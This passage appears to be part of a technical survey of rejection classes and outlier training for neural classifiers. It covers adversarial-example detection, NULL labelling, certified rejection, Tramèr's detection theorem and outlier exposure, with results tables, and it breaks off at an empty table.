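Adversarial training asks a network to classify altered images correctly. In 2017 some researchers tried what looked like an easier task. They put altered images in a separate class, so that the network could refuse them without working out their original class. These images are not strictly negative examples, because a person can still classify them, but a refusal often does much less harm than a wrong answer.

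### An outlier class for altered inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, began by showing that altered images differ statistically from ordinary ones. They used a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data come from the same source. With 50 digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, the test found the difference in all of 200 trials. But it cannot tell which images in a batch someone has altered, so they also trained classifiers to recognise single altered inputs:

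1. They trained a network on the original data.
2. They altered training images to make this network misclassify them.
3. They trained a new network on both sets, with all the altered images in one extra class. Each batch had two ordinary images for every altered one.
4. They altered test images to fool the new network, and counted how many it rejected, how many it still classified correctly and how many it got wrong.

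Besides the fast gradient sign method, the experiments used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixel that does most to push the image towards another class. On MNIST, JSMA changed about 20 of the 784 pixels on average, while the gradient sign method changes them all.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Rejected | Classified correctly | Wrong |
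|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, 0.275 | Gradient sign, 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | Gradient sign, 0.1 | 77.16% | 2.04% | 20.8% |
| JSMA | Gradient sign, 0.4 | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| Gradient sign, 0.275 | JSMA | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

A network trained on gradient sign images rejected almost all images from that attack but missed nine out of ten JSMA images. This is probably because the gradient sign method changes the background so visibly. Most of the background of an MNIST digit is completely black, and a change of 0.275 turns much of it grey. A network that learned only to look for grey backgrounds would miss a JSMA image with 20 changed pixels. Training on JSMA images gave better protection against gradient sign images, but it also led the network to reject some clean digits. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that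 JSMA images lie between the digit classes, while gradient sign images lie away from all of them.

The extra class lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On a medical data set of blood samples, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.4%. On DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps labelled as harmless or malicious, accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average, but the extra class gave little protection. The JSMA attack still fooled the network, although it had to change an average of 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

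How well the extra class worked also depended on the type of model. On the medical data, logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, misclassified 87.2% of the most strongly altered samples even with the extra class. A network with a single hidden layer of four units misclassified 0.7%.

### NULL labelling

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can train a substitute on similar data, alter images to fool the substitute and send them to the real system. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained and tuned a substitute on only 150 labelled digits. They then changed 10% of the pixels in each image so that the substitute would classify it as a digit of their choice. Of the images that fooled the substitute, 66% also fooled an ordinary network that the researchers had never queried.

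The paper adds a rejection class called NULL as its defence. It cites Bromley and Denker's 1993 note on training with rubbish as earlier work. It describes the older approach as training the network to give every valid class equal probability on rubbish inputs, then rejecting inputs with low confidence. The paper also tests this approach, which made the network more robust but gave a worse trade-off than the NULL class between accuracy on clean images and detection of altered ones.

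Hosseini and colleagues made the training target for an altered image depend on the size of the change, because a network taught to label every altered image NULL would also learn to reject new digits that differ a little from the training set. To set the targets, they trained the network briefly on clean images and then ran a simple attack on separate validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the network made a mistake. The NULL probability for a change of $n$ pixels is the share of these images that the network got wrong after fewer than $n$ changes. For example, if the network got 40% of the images wrong before the twelfth change, an image with 12 changed pixels gets a NULL probability of 0.4. The probability rises with $n$ until it reaches 1.

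The main training then repeats two steps. The first holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for a harmful change $\delta$ to an image $x$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\ z_T;\ \theta) \quad \text{with exactly } n \text{ pixels changed}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $n$ is a random number between 1 and the smallest number for which the NULL probability is 1. The vector $z_T$ has $1/K$ for each of the $K$ valid classes and 0 for NULL. The search therefore looks for an image that leaves the network undecided among the valid classes without making it answer NULL. The second step holds the change fixed and adjusts the weights:

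$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\ell(x,\ z;\ \theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x+\delta^*,\ z_A;\ \theta)$$

The number $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, divides the training between clean and altered images. The target $z$ for a clean image gives the correct class a probability $q$ slightly below 1 and shares the rest among the other valid classes. The target $z_A$ for an altered image gives NULL its probability $p$ and scales down the others:

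$$\text{correct class: } q(1-p), \qquad \text{each other valid class: } \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1}, \qquad \text{NULL: } p$$

For digits, $K = 10$ and $q = 0.9$. If $p$ is 0.4, the correct digit has a target of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, each of the nine others has 0.1 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.0067, and NULL has 0.4. The correct digit still has the highest target, so the network learns to classify the image as that digit. When $p$ exceeds 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, NULL has the highest target, so the network learns to reject images changed that much.

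On MNIST, the trained network classified 99.46% of clean digits correctly, versus 99.35% for an ordinary network of the same design, and no transferred attack succeeded. On German traffic signs, its accuracy was 97.37%, versus 97.77% for the ordinary network. Attacks that changed only a few pixels almost never succeeded, and attacks that changed every pixel slightly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The network usually classified signs with small changes correctly and rejected those with large changes, so its errors came mostly from changes of moderate size.

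All of these attackers worked without seeing the network and trained their substitutes on very little data. Grosse and colleagues instead gave their attacker the defended network's entire training set. On DREBIN, when this attacker's substitute also had an outlier class, 35.8% of the altered apps fooled the defended network. NULL labelling's perfect record on digits may therefore be partly due to weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner later reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, defeated detectors of this kind.

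### Training against the worst alteration

Grosse and colleagues computed their altered training images once, from an earlier network. A harder kind of training looks for the worst alteration of each image against the current network at every step, and counts rejection of that image as a success. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained classifiers in this way. If $y$ is the correct class and $a$ the rejection class, the main part of their loss is

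$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[-\log\big(p_y(x+\delta) + p_a(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Training minimises this loss over the weights, and the loss itself contains a maximum over alterations, so this is called a min-max problem. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi approximated it with a search that takes many small gradient steps.

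Suppose the network assigns the worst alteration of a 4 a probability of 0.3 for "4", 0.6 for rejection and 0.1 for "9". The bracket is then $-\log(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.11$. The loss on this image would be $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ in ordinary adversarial training and $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ if the image were treated as an outlier. The combined loss penalizes only the 0.1 for "9", so the network can either classify the image as a 4 or reject it.

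A network that rejected every input would reduce the second term to zero, but the first term would be very large, because that term penalizes any output other than the correct class on clean images. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Laidlaw and Feizi measured two kinds of error separately. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network misclassifies or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the network accepts them as a wrong class.

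This joint training was compared with a simpler method, which takes a network with ordinary adversarial training and rejects any input within a distance $\gamma$ of a class boundary. Let $F(m)$ be the share of clean inputs that the network misclassifies or that lie closer than $m$ to a boundary. The natural error is $F(\gamma)$. To succeed, an attacker has to move an input across a boundary and more than $\gamma$ beyond it. If the attacker can move an input by at most $\epsilon$, that is possible only for inputs that start misclassified or within $\epsilon-\gamma$ of a boundary, so the adversarial error is at most $F(\epsilon-\gamma)$.

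The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

| Method | Clean: correct | Clean: rejected | Clean: wrong | Pure noise rejected | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, $\gamma=0$ | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Distance rule, $\gamma=4/255$ | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 29.2% |
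| Distance rule, $\gamma=8/255$ | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Joint training, $\lambda=1/2$ | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 0% | 55.2% |
| Joint training, $\lambda=1$ | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Joint training, $\lambda=2$ | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 20.1% |
| Joint training, $\lambda=4$ | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 100% | 13.9% |

In every setting, protection against attacks required rejecting many clean photographs. The jointly trained network had to reject 45.3% of them to bring the adversarial error down to 13.9%. When it rejected only 3.7%, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Many of the rejected photographs were ones the network would otherwise have misclassified, and with $\lambda=1$ it misclassified only 1.8% of clean photographs outright.

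Joint training had an adversarial error about one to four points lower than the distance rule at the same accuracy on clean photographs. This comparison interpolates between the distance rule's settings. The advantage may be larger, because Laidlaw and Feizi tested joint training against six attacks and counted a success by any of them, but tested the distance rule against only one. Joint training is also much faster in use, because the distance rule needs a search around every input.

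With $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the jointly trained networks rejected practically all pure noise, although their training set contained none. But noise is the easiest kind of negative to reject. The guard units of the 1990s also rejected almost all random patterns, yet they accepted most letters. Laidlaw and Feizi's table has no comparable test with photographs of other objects.

The loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unavoidable. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) found that, in a two-class problem, a classifier with a rejection option can become more robust only by performing worse on clean inputs, whichever region it rejects. Their experiments on MNIST showed the same trade-off with more classes.

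### Certified rejection

The adversarial errors in the table come from particular attacks, so a stronger attack could raise them. A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input, that no change within the limit can succeed. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami et al., 2021) extended such proofs to networks with a rejection class.

The proofs use interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Without an attack, the unit's weighted sum is 0.7. The attacker can raise it to 1.0 with inputs of 0.6 and 0.2, or lower it to 0.4 with inputs of 0.4 and 0.4. The program passes the range from 0.4 to 1.0 to the next layer and repeats the calculation up to the outputs. This is fast, but it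 assumes that every unit can reach its extreme at the same time. The ranges therefore widen from layer to layer, and the program may fail to find a proof for an input that is safe.

With a rejection class, the program has to show that no wrong class can beat both the correct class and the rejection class. If $z_y$, $z_a$ and $z_k$ are the raw outputs for the correct class, the rejection class and a wrong class $k$, the condition is

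$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max\big(z_y - z_k,\ z_a - z_k\big) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } k$$

For example, let $t$ run from 0 for no change to 1 for the largest change in some direction. Suppose the correct class leads the wrong class by $1-2t$, and the rejection class leads the wrong class by $2t-0.5$. The first lead is negative at $t=1$ and the second is negative at $t=0$, so neither lead alone rules out the wrong class. Their average is 0.25 for every $t$, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one lead is always positive and the wrong class never wins. The general method searches for the weighted average of the leads that gives the strongest guarantee.

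In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) went on to use several rejection classes, for a geometric reason. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with a third of them ordinary and clustered around 0, and the rest adversarial and split evenly between clusters around −10 and +10. A single rejection class with a linear output can cover only one side of the line, so it misses half of the adversarial inputs, and the error is about 34%. Two rejection classes can cover one side each, which lowers the error to about 0.5%. Dhamija and colleagues had objected to a single rejection class for a similar reason.

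Adding more rejection classes did not always help. When Baharlouei and colleagues gave a small network ten rejection classes, several of them learned to detect the same altered images, and the network did worse than with one. They restored the benefit of extra classes by adding a penalty to the loss for rejection classes that contribute too little. Without the penalty, the best number of rejection classes was three for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10.

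The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for larger networks. Clean error counts both misclassified and rejected photographs. "No proof" is the share of test photographs for which the program could not rule out a successful attack.

| Network | Clean error, 8/255 | No proof, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | No proof, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection class, interval bounds | 50.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
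| No rejection class, tighter bounds | 54.0% | 66.9% | 66.1% | 76.8% |
| One rejection class | 55.6% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Several rejection classes | 56.7% | 61.5% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Several rejection classes, tighter proof | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 62.8% |

For changes of up to 8/255, one rejection class reduced the share without a proof by 4.8 points compared with plain interval bounds, but raised the clean error by 5.1 points. It helped more at 16/255, where it reduced the share without a proof by almost nine points compared with the better of the two networks without rejection and barely changed the clean error. Using several rejection classes gained another two to three points. The further gain in the last row comes from a slower and more exact proof method, and the table has no result for that method with one rejection class.

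The figures for 16/255 also show that the network wrongly rejected at least 3.4% of the clean photographs, and it may have rejected many more. The proof counts rejection as a success, even for a clean photograph, but no proof can exist for a clean photograph that the network assigns to a wrong class. At most 62.8% of the clean photographs can therefore be misclassified in this way, and rejections must account for the rest of the 66.3% clean error.

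The best certified network for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 43% of clean photographs correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi's network with $\lambda=1$ and the same limit on changes classified 68% of them correctly, but had no proof of robustness.

### Detection and classification at half the distance

For a given size of change, rejecting an adversarial input is easier than classifying it correctly. If an attacker may change each pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, every digit can become the same uniform grey. No classifier can then tell which digit it was, but a detector can reject grey images. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, this advantage is a factor of two in the size of change.

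In Tramèr's definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects. The theorem turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on at least the same share of inputs at distance $\epsilon/2$. When the classifier receives an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

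1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a class, the classifier returns that class.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that input.

The attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, so $x$ itself lies within the range of the search. The detector accepts $x$, so the search always finds something. It may find another input $x'$ first, but the distance $d$ between $x$ and $x'$ cannot exceed $\epsilon$:

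$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Within this distance of $x$, the detector accepts an input only if it gives the correct class. The classifier's answer is therefore right.

Tramèr took the idea from error-correcting codes. If 000 and 111 are the only valid messages, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But it can correct only one. If 010 arrives and at most one digit has flipped, the sender must have sent 000, because 111 is two flips away.

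The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified input within $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result. The point halfway between $x$ and the altered input must have the same class as the altered input, because the detector accepted that input. It must also have the correct class, because the classifier is robust around $x$. The altered input is therefore classified correctly. The detector fails on every clean input on which the classifier was not robust. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule with $\gamma = \epsilon/2$ approximates this detector.

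Neither construction is practical in its exact form, because the search takes far too long. Even if each of the 784 pixel values in an image of a digit could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be about $10^{374}$ images to check. The theorem therefore leaves open whether detection is easier for a system with a realistic amount of computing time.

The construction needs no additional training data, however, and Tramèr argues that this makes the theorem useful. Adversarially trained classifiers could already classify all the altered CIFAR-10 training images correctly and failed only on new ones, which suggests that robust classifiers lacked data rather than computing time. Nobody knew how to make a classifier much more robust by giving it more time to compute. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the results are probably wrong, though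 its developers may have made a breakthrough without noticing.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported clean error of 5%, with false alarms on at most 20% of clean images and misses on at most 19% of images altered by changes of size 4, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Even if none of these failures overlapped, the detector would be robust on 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images. By the theorem, a classifier could then be robust on 56% of images for changes of size 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

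The reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a robust classifier much better than the best at the time. One of the 12 was the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, whose results implied at least 98% accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, while the best robust classifier reached 94%. Most of the developers had tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

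The theorem can cast doubt on a result without refuting it, but one result has a problem that is visible without the theorem. The threat model for one MNIST detector allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which no detector can reject without also rejecting ordinary 9s.

Weak attacks cannot inflate certified results, which fit the factor of two closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier without rejection was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 4/255, and the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues was robust on 37% at 8/255. When both distances doubled, the figures fell to 33% and 32%. A rejection class thus allowed a network to withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy. This gain was much smaller than the early detection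 rates of over 99% had suggested.

Researchers are still looking for ways to reject attacks that a detector has not trained on. *Learning to Verify* (2026) lists this as a requirement for detectors, along with balancing accuracy on clean inputs, robustness and rejection. The approaches it describes include networks with separate outputs for the class and the decision to reject, checks on whether several models agree, and training on only a few examples of each attack.

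## 2018 to 2022: large sets of outliers as negative examples

Most unfamiliar inputs reach a classifier by accident and have not been altered to fool it. In the 1990s, designers who wanted to train against them had trouble finding realistic negative examples. By the late 2010s, anyone could download millions of photographs and sentences and use those that belonged to none of the classifier's classes. To measure how much these negatives helped, researchers first needed to know how well a network performed without them.

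### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, scored each input by its highest softmax probability and used no negative examples. Their digit network gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and the network gave most digits higher confidence than the noise.

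The score worked well for some unfamiliar inputs and badly for others. Its AUROC was 0.95 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for the digit network tested against typed characters. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it was 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against words from blogs, which are more similar to newspaper text.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, an early attempt to beat it. The paper rejected training on outliers because there can be infinitely many of them, the same coverage objection raised in the 1990s. ODIN instead rescales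 the logits and changes the input slightly to widen the gap in softmax scores, and the paper reports a drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But its developers had tuned the settings to each source of test outliers. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tuned ODIN on separate outliers in *OpenOOD v1.5*, it did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10.

### Letters as negatives for a digit reader

Dhamija and colleagues compared a plain threshold with three ways of training on negatives. The first was a rejection class, or "background class". The second was the uniform target, which they called the Entropic Open-Set loss. The third, the Objectosphere loss, adds a penalty on the features that feed into the logits.

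The penalty builds on a pattern they saw in an ordinary digit network. If $F(x)$ is the list of features for an input, its length $\lVert F(x)\rVert$ averaged 95 for digits but only 32 for Devanagari characters. In a network whose last layer has no constant terms, features of length zero make every logit zero, and the softmax then gives an even split. The Objectosphere loss therefore adds

$$\lambda\,\lVert F(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ for a negative}, \qquad \lambda \max\big(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\ 0\big)^2 \ \text{ for a valid example}$$

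to the uniform-target loss. The first term shrinks the features of negatives, and the second pushes those of valid examples out to a length of at least $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 50, a letter with features of length 30 incurs a penalty of $900\lambda$, a digit of the same length $400\lambda$, and a digit of length 60 nothing. After this training the average length was 77 for digits and 2 for Devanagari characters, although no Devanagari had been in the training set.

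Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit networks with handwritten Latin letters as negative examples. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they used half of the class groups in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and kept the other half for testing. The table shows the share of familiar inputs that each network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold was set to accept 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

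| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar test inputs | Threshold only | Rejection class | Uniform target | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Typed characters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
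| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The Devanagari result is much better evidence of generalisation than the random negatives of 1995 provided. Training on one script taught the network to reject another almost completely, although the two scripts have a lot in common, since both consist of handwritten strokes. The gains were far smaller with photographs, and the uniform target did worse against house numbers than training without negatives. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length raised the Objectosphere network's two CIFAR-10 results to 43.3% and 54.5%.

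Dhamija and colleagues also found that a network trained to classify digits, with letters as negatives, rejected photographs, but one trained with photographs as negatives did not become robust to letters. A network needs only a crude difference, such as texture, to tell photographs from digits, and that difference does not help it tell letters from digits.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the same uniform target with far more varied negatives. Their method, outlier exposure, minimises

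$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct class of a familiar input $x$, and $x'$ is an outlier. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. In most of the image experiments they first trained a network in the ordinary way and then continued for ten more passes with outliers added.

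The training outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. Those for larger images came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and those for text came from Wikipedia. The test outliers came from other sources, including textures, scenes and several kinds of noise. To keep the training and test outliers separate, the team removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from the larger version. They also chose $\lambda$ using separate validation outliers.

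Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, which reverses the definition used so far. The table lists this share as "false alarms", averaged over all the test outliers.

| Familiar inputs | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, outlier exposure | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
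| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved as well. For one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.893.

The house-number network is the closest match to the digit readers of the 1990s. Training on outliers helped it detect letters, even though the outliers were mostly photographs of ordinary things. When set to catch 95% of the letters, it wrongly flagged 6.4% of the house numbers before outlier exposure and 0.1% after it. Vasconcelos's networks had rejected only about a third of letters while misreading or refusing one digit in seven. Most of the improvement over Vasconcelos's networks cannot be due to outliers,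 since the newer network was already good without them. The letters also came from a different image collection from the house numbers, so the network may have partly detected the change of source.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of the Tiny Images, and a random 50,000 of them worked almost as well. A CIFAR-100 network that used all of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved on the baseline. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively.

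Familiar images with noise added did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the look of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. Similarly, unless Wikipedia sentences were first made to look more like the familiar text, the network could distinguish them by some easy cue, and the resulting detector was weaker. Concentrating on the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made the detector slightly worse at detecting noise.

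### What an ideal network learns from outliers

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what a network would learn from outliers if it had unlimited data and minimised its loss perfectly. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs at $x$, $q(x)$ the density of training outliers, and $a$ the share of familiar inputs in the training set. The ratio of familiar inputs to outliers in the training data at $x$ is then $a\,p(x)$ to $(1-a)\,q(x)$.

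The cross-entropy is lowest when each output equals the share of examples with that label. For a rejection class, this share is

$$r(x) = \frac{(1-a)\,q(x)}{a\,p(x) + (1-a)\,q(x)}$$

which is the probability that an input at $x$ is an outlier, provided that the inputs in use are mixed in the same way as the training set. If $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for a familiar input at $x$, the output for that class is $(1-r(x))\,P(k \mid x)$.

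With a uniform target there is no extra output, and an outlier counts as $1/K$ of an example of every class. The ideal output for class $k$ is therefore

$$(1-r(x))\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{r(x)}{K}$$

In outlier exposure, $\lambda$ corresponds to the ratio $(1-a)/a$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 is equivalent to a training set in which two thirds of the examples are familiar.

The uniform target mixes the probability that an input is an outlier with uncertainty about its class, while a rejection class keeps them separate. Suppose there are ten classes and an input has a 0.5 probability of being an outlier, but would clearly belong to one class if it were familiar. Its highest output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A second input is certainly familiar, but has a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.45 for another. Its highest output is also 0.55, so any threshold on the highest output accepts both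 inputs or rejects both. The output for a rejection class would be 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which a rejection class would work better than a uniform target. One-euro coins have a common side and a side that differs by country. A network that names the country from a photograph can only give an even split across countries when it sees the common side. If poker chips are the training outliers, a uniform target trains the network to give an even split for them too, so it isn't trained to distinguish chips from coins showing the common side. A network with a rejection class can easily separate them.

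The mixture can also be an advantage, because $r(x)$ reflects the outliers used in training and may be unreliable for others. An unfamiliar input that $r(x)$ fails to flag may still be hard to assign to any one class, and a score that includes the class probabilities can detect it. A network with a rejection class can also use these probabilities if the system thresholds the highest output among the valid classes.

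The formula also connects two older methods, training on random noise and density estimation. If the outliers are uniform random noise, $q(x)$ is the same everywhere, so $r(x)$ falls whenever $p(x)$ rises. An ideal network trained on random patterns, as Linden and Kindermann proposed in 1989, would therefore rank inputs in the same order as a density estimate.

For natural images, neither method works well in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, which it did perfectly. On seven other kinds of unfamiliar input, its average AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the density of images, averaged 0.57. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that PixelCNN++ gave images of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.16. Outlier exposure raised this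 to 0.76. These results count against the 2014 hope that a density model would solve the problem, at least for the models tested.

### Rejection class and uniform target in practice

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a rejection class performed worse than the uniform target. Separate outputs for each class, trained towards low values on outliers, came close to the uniform target, with an AUROC of 0.971 on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the rejection class and the uniform target again, using the same design and training schedule for both. The next table gives the average FPR95 in its usual sense, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. For the rejection class, it shows results from thresholding the extra output and from thresholding the highest valid class.

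| Familiar inputs | Training outliers | No outliers | Uniform target | Rejection class, extra output | Rejection class, highest valid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 53.0% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 64.6% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 67.6% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 82.3% | 34.9% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
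| Animals from ImageNet | Rest of ImageNet | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The three scores that use outliers average 19.5%, 19.3% and 19.6% over the five rows, so the choice of target hardly matters here. A rejection class groups all negatives in one region, which may have hurt Dhamija and colleagues' network because it had only two features, but this grouping seems to do little harm in larger networks.

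Another experiment shows that training on outliers can change the features a network learns. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a separate output for detecting outliers. This output shared only the earlier layers with the class outputs, whose part of the loss included no outliers. Even so, when outliers were detected by thresholding the class outputs alone, the average FPR95 fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. Presumably the shared layers had kept information that an ordinary classifier discards. There was no such gain on CIFAR-100.

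The choice between the two targets can depend on convenience. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detection methods on plant diseases, added an outlier class to a five-class network. Adding a class disrupts the features of a finished classifier, so the experiment retrained the network from general ImageNet weights. Outlier exposure could instead continue training the existing classifier. The paper treats the extra class as a rough upper limit on what is possible when the designer knows the outliers in advance.

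Researchers also still use rejection classes for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) describe one such method with a single outlier class and another with several. They note that researchers have tested these methods mainly on everyday photographs, and warn that outlier exposure can use up capacity a network needs to learn the rare classes. Their own medical imaging system detects outliers with a separate component.

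### Inputs that resemble neither set

The coverage problem can also be described in terms of the densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. Where both are zero, $r(x)$ is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Where both are merely tiny, $r(x)$ is defined, but the network can't learn its value from any realistic training set. Suppose a training set has a million familiar images and a million outliers, and that such a set would contain, on average, 0.000001 familiar images and 0.000000001 outliers of some new kind. The ideal $r(x)$ for that kind of input is then about 0.001, and the network should accept it. If the two numbers are swapped, $r(x)$ is about 0.999, and the network should reject it. In both cases the training set almost certainly contains no such input, so the loss is the same whatever the network does with it.

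Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend drawing outliers from a distribution whose density is above zero everywhere, so that the formula is defined for every input. Uniform noise meets this condition but still fails, so the condition is not enough. In practice, the network's output for a new kind of input depends on which features it has learned to use, and therefore on the particular outliers in its training set.

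The next table shows the size of this effect for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a uniform target. It gives their FPR95 first on new images from the same source as the training outliers, then on other inputs.

| Training outliers | Same source | Classrooms | Faces | Uniform noise | Smooth noise | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
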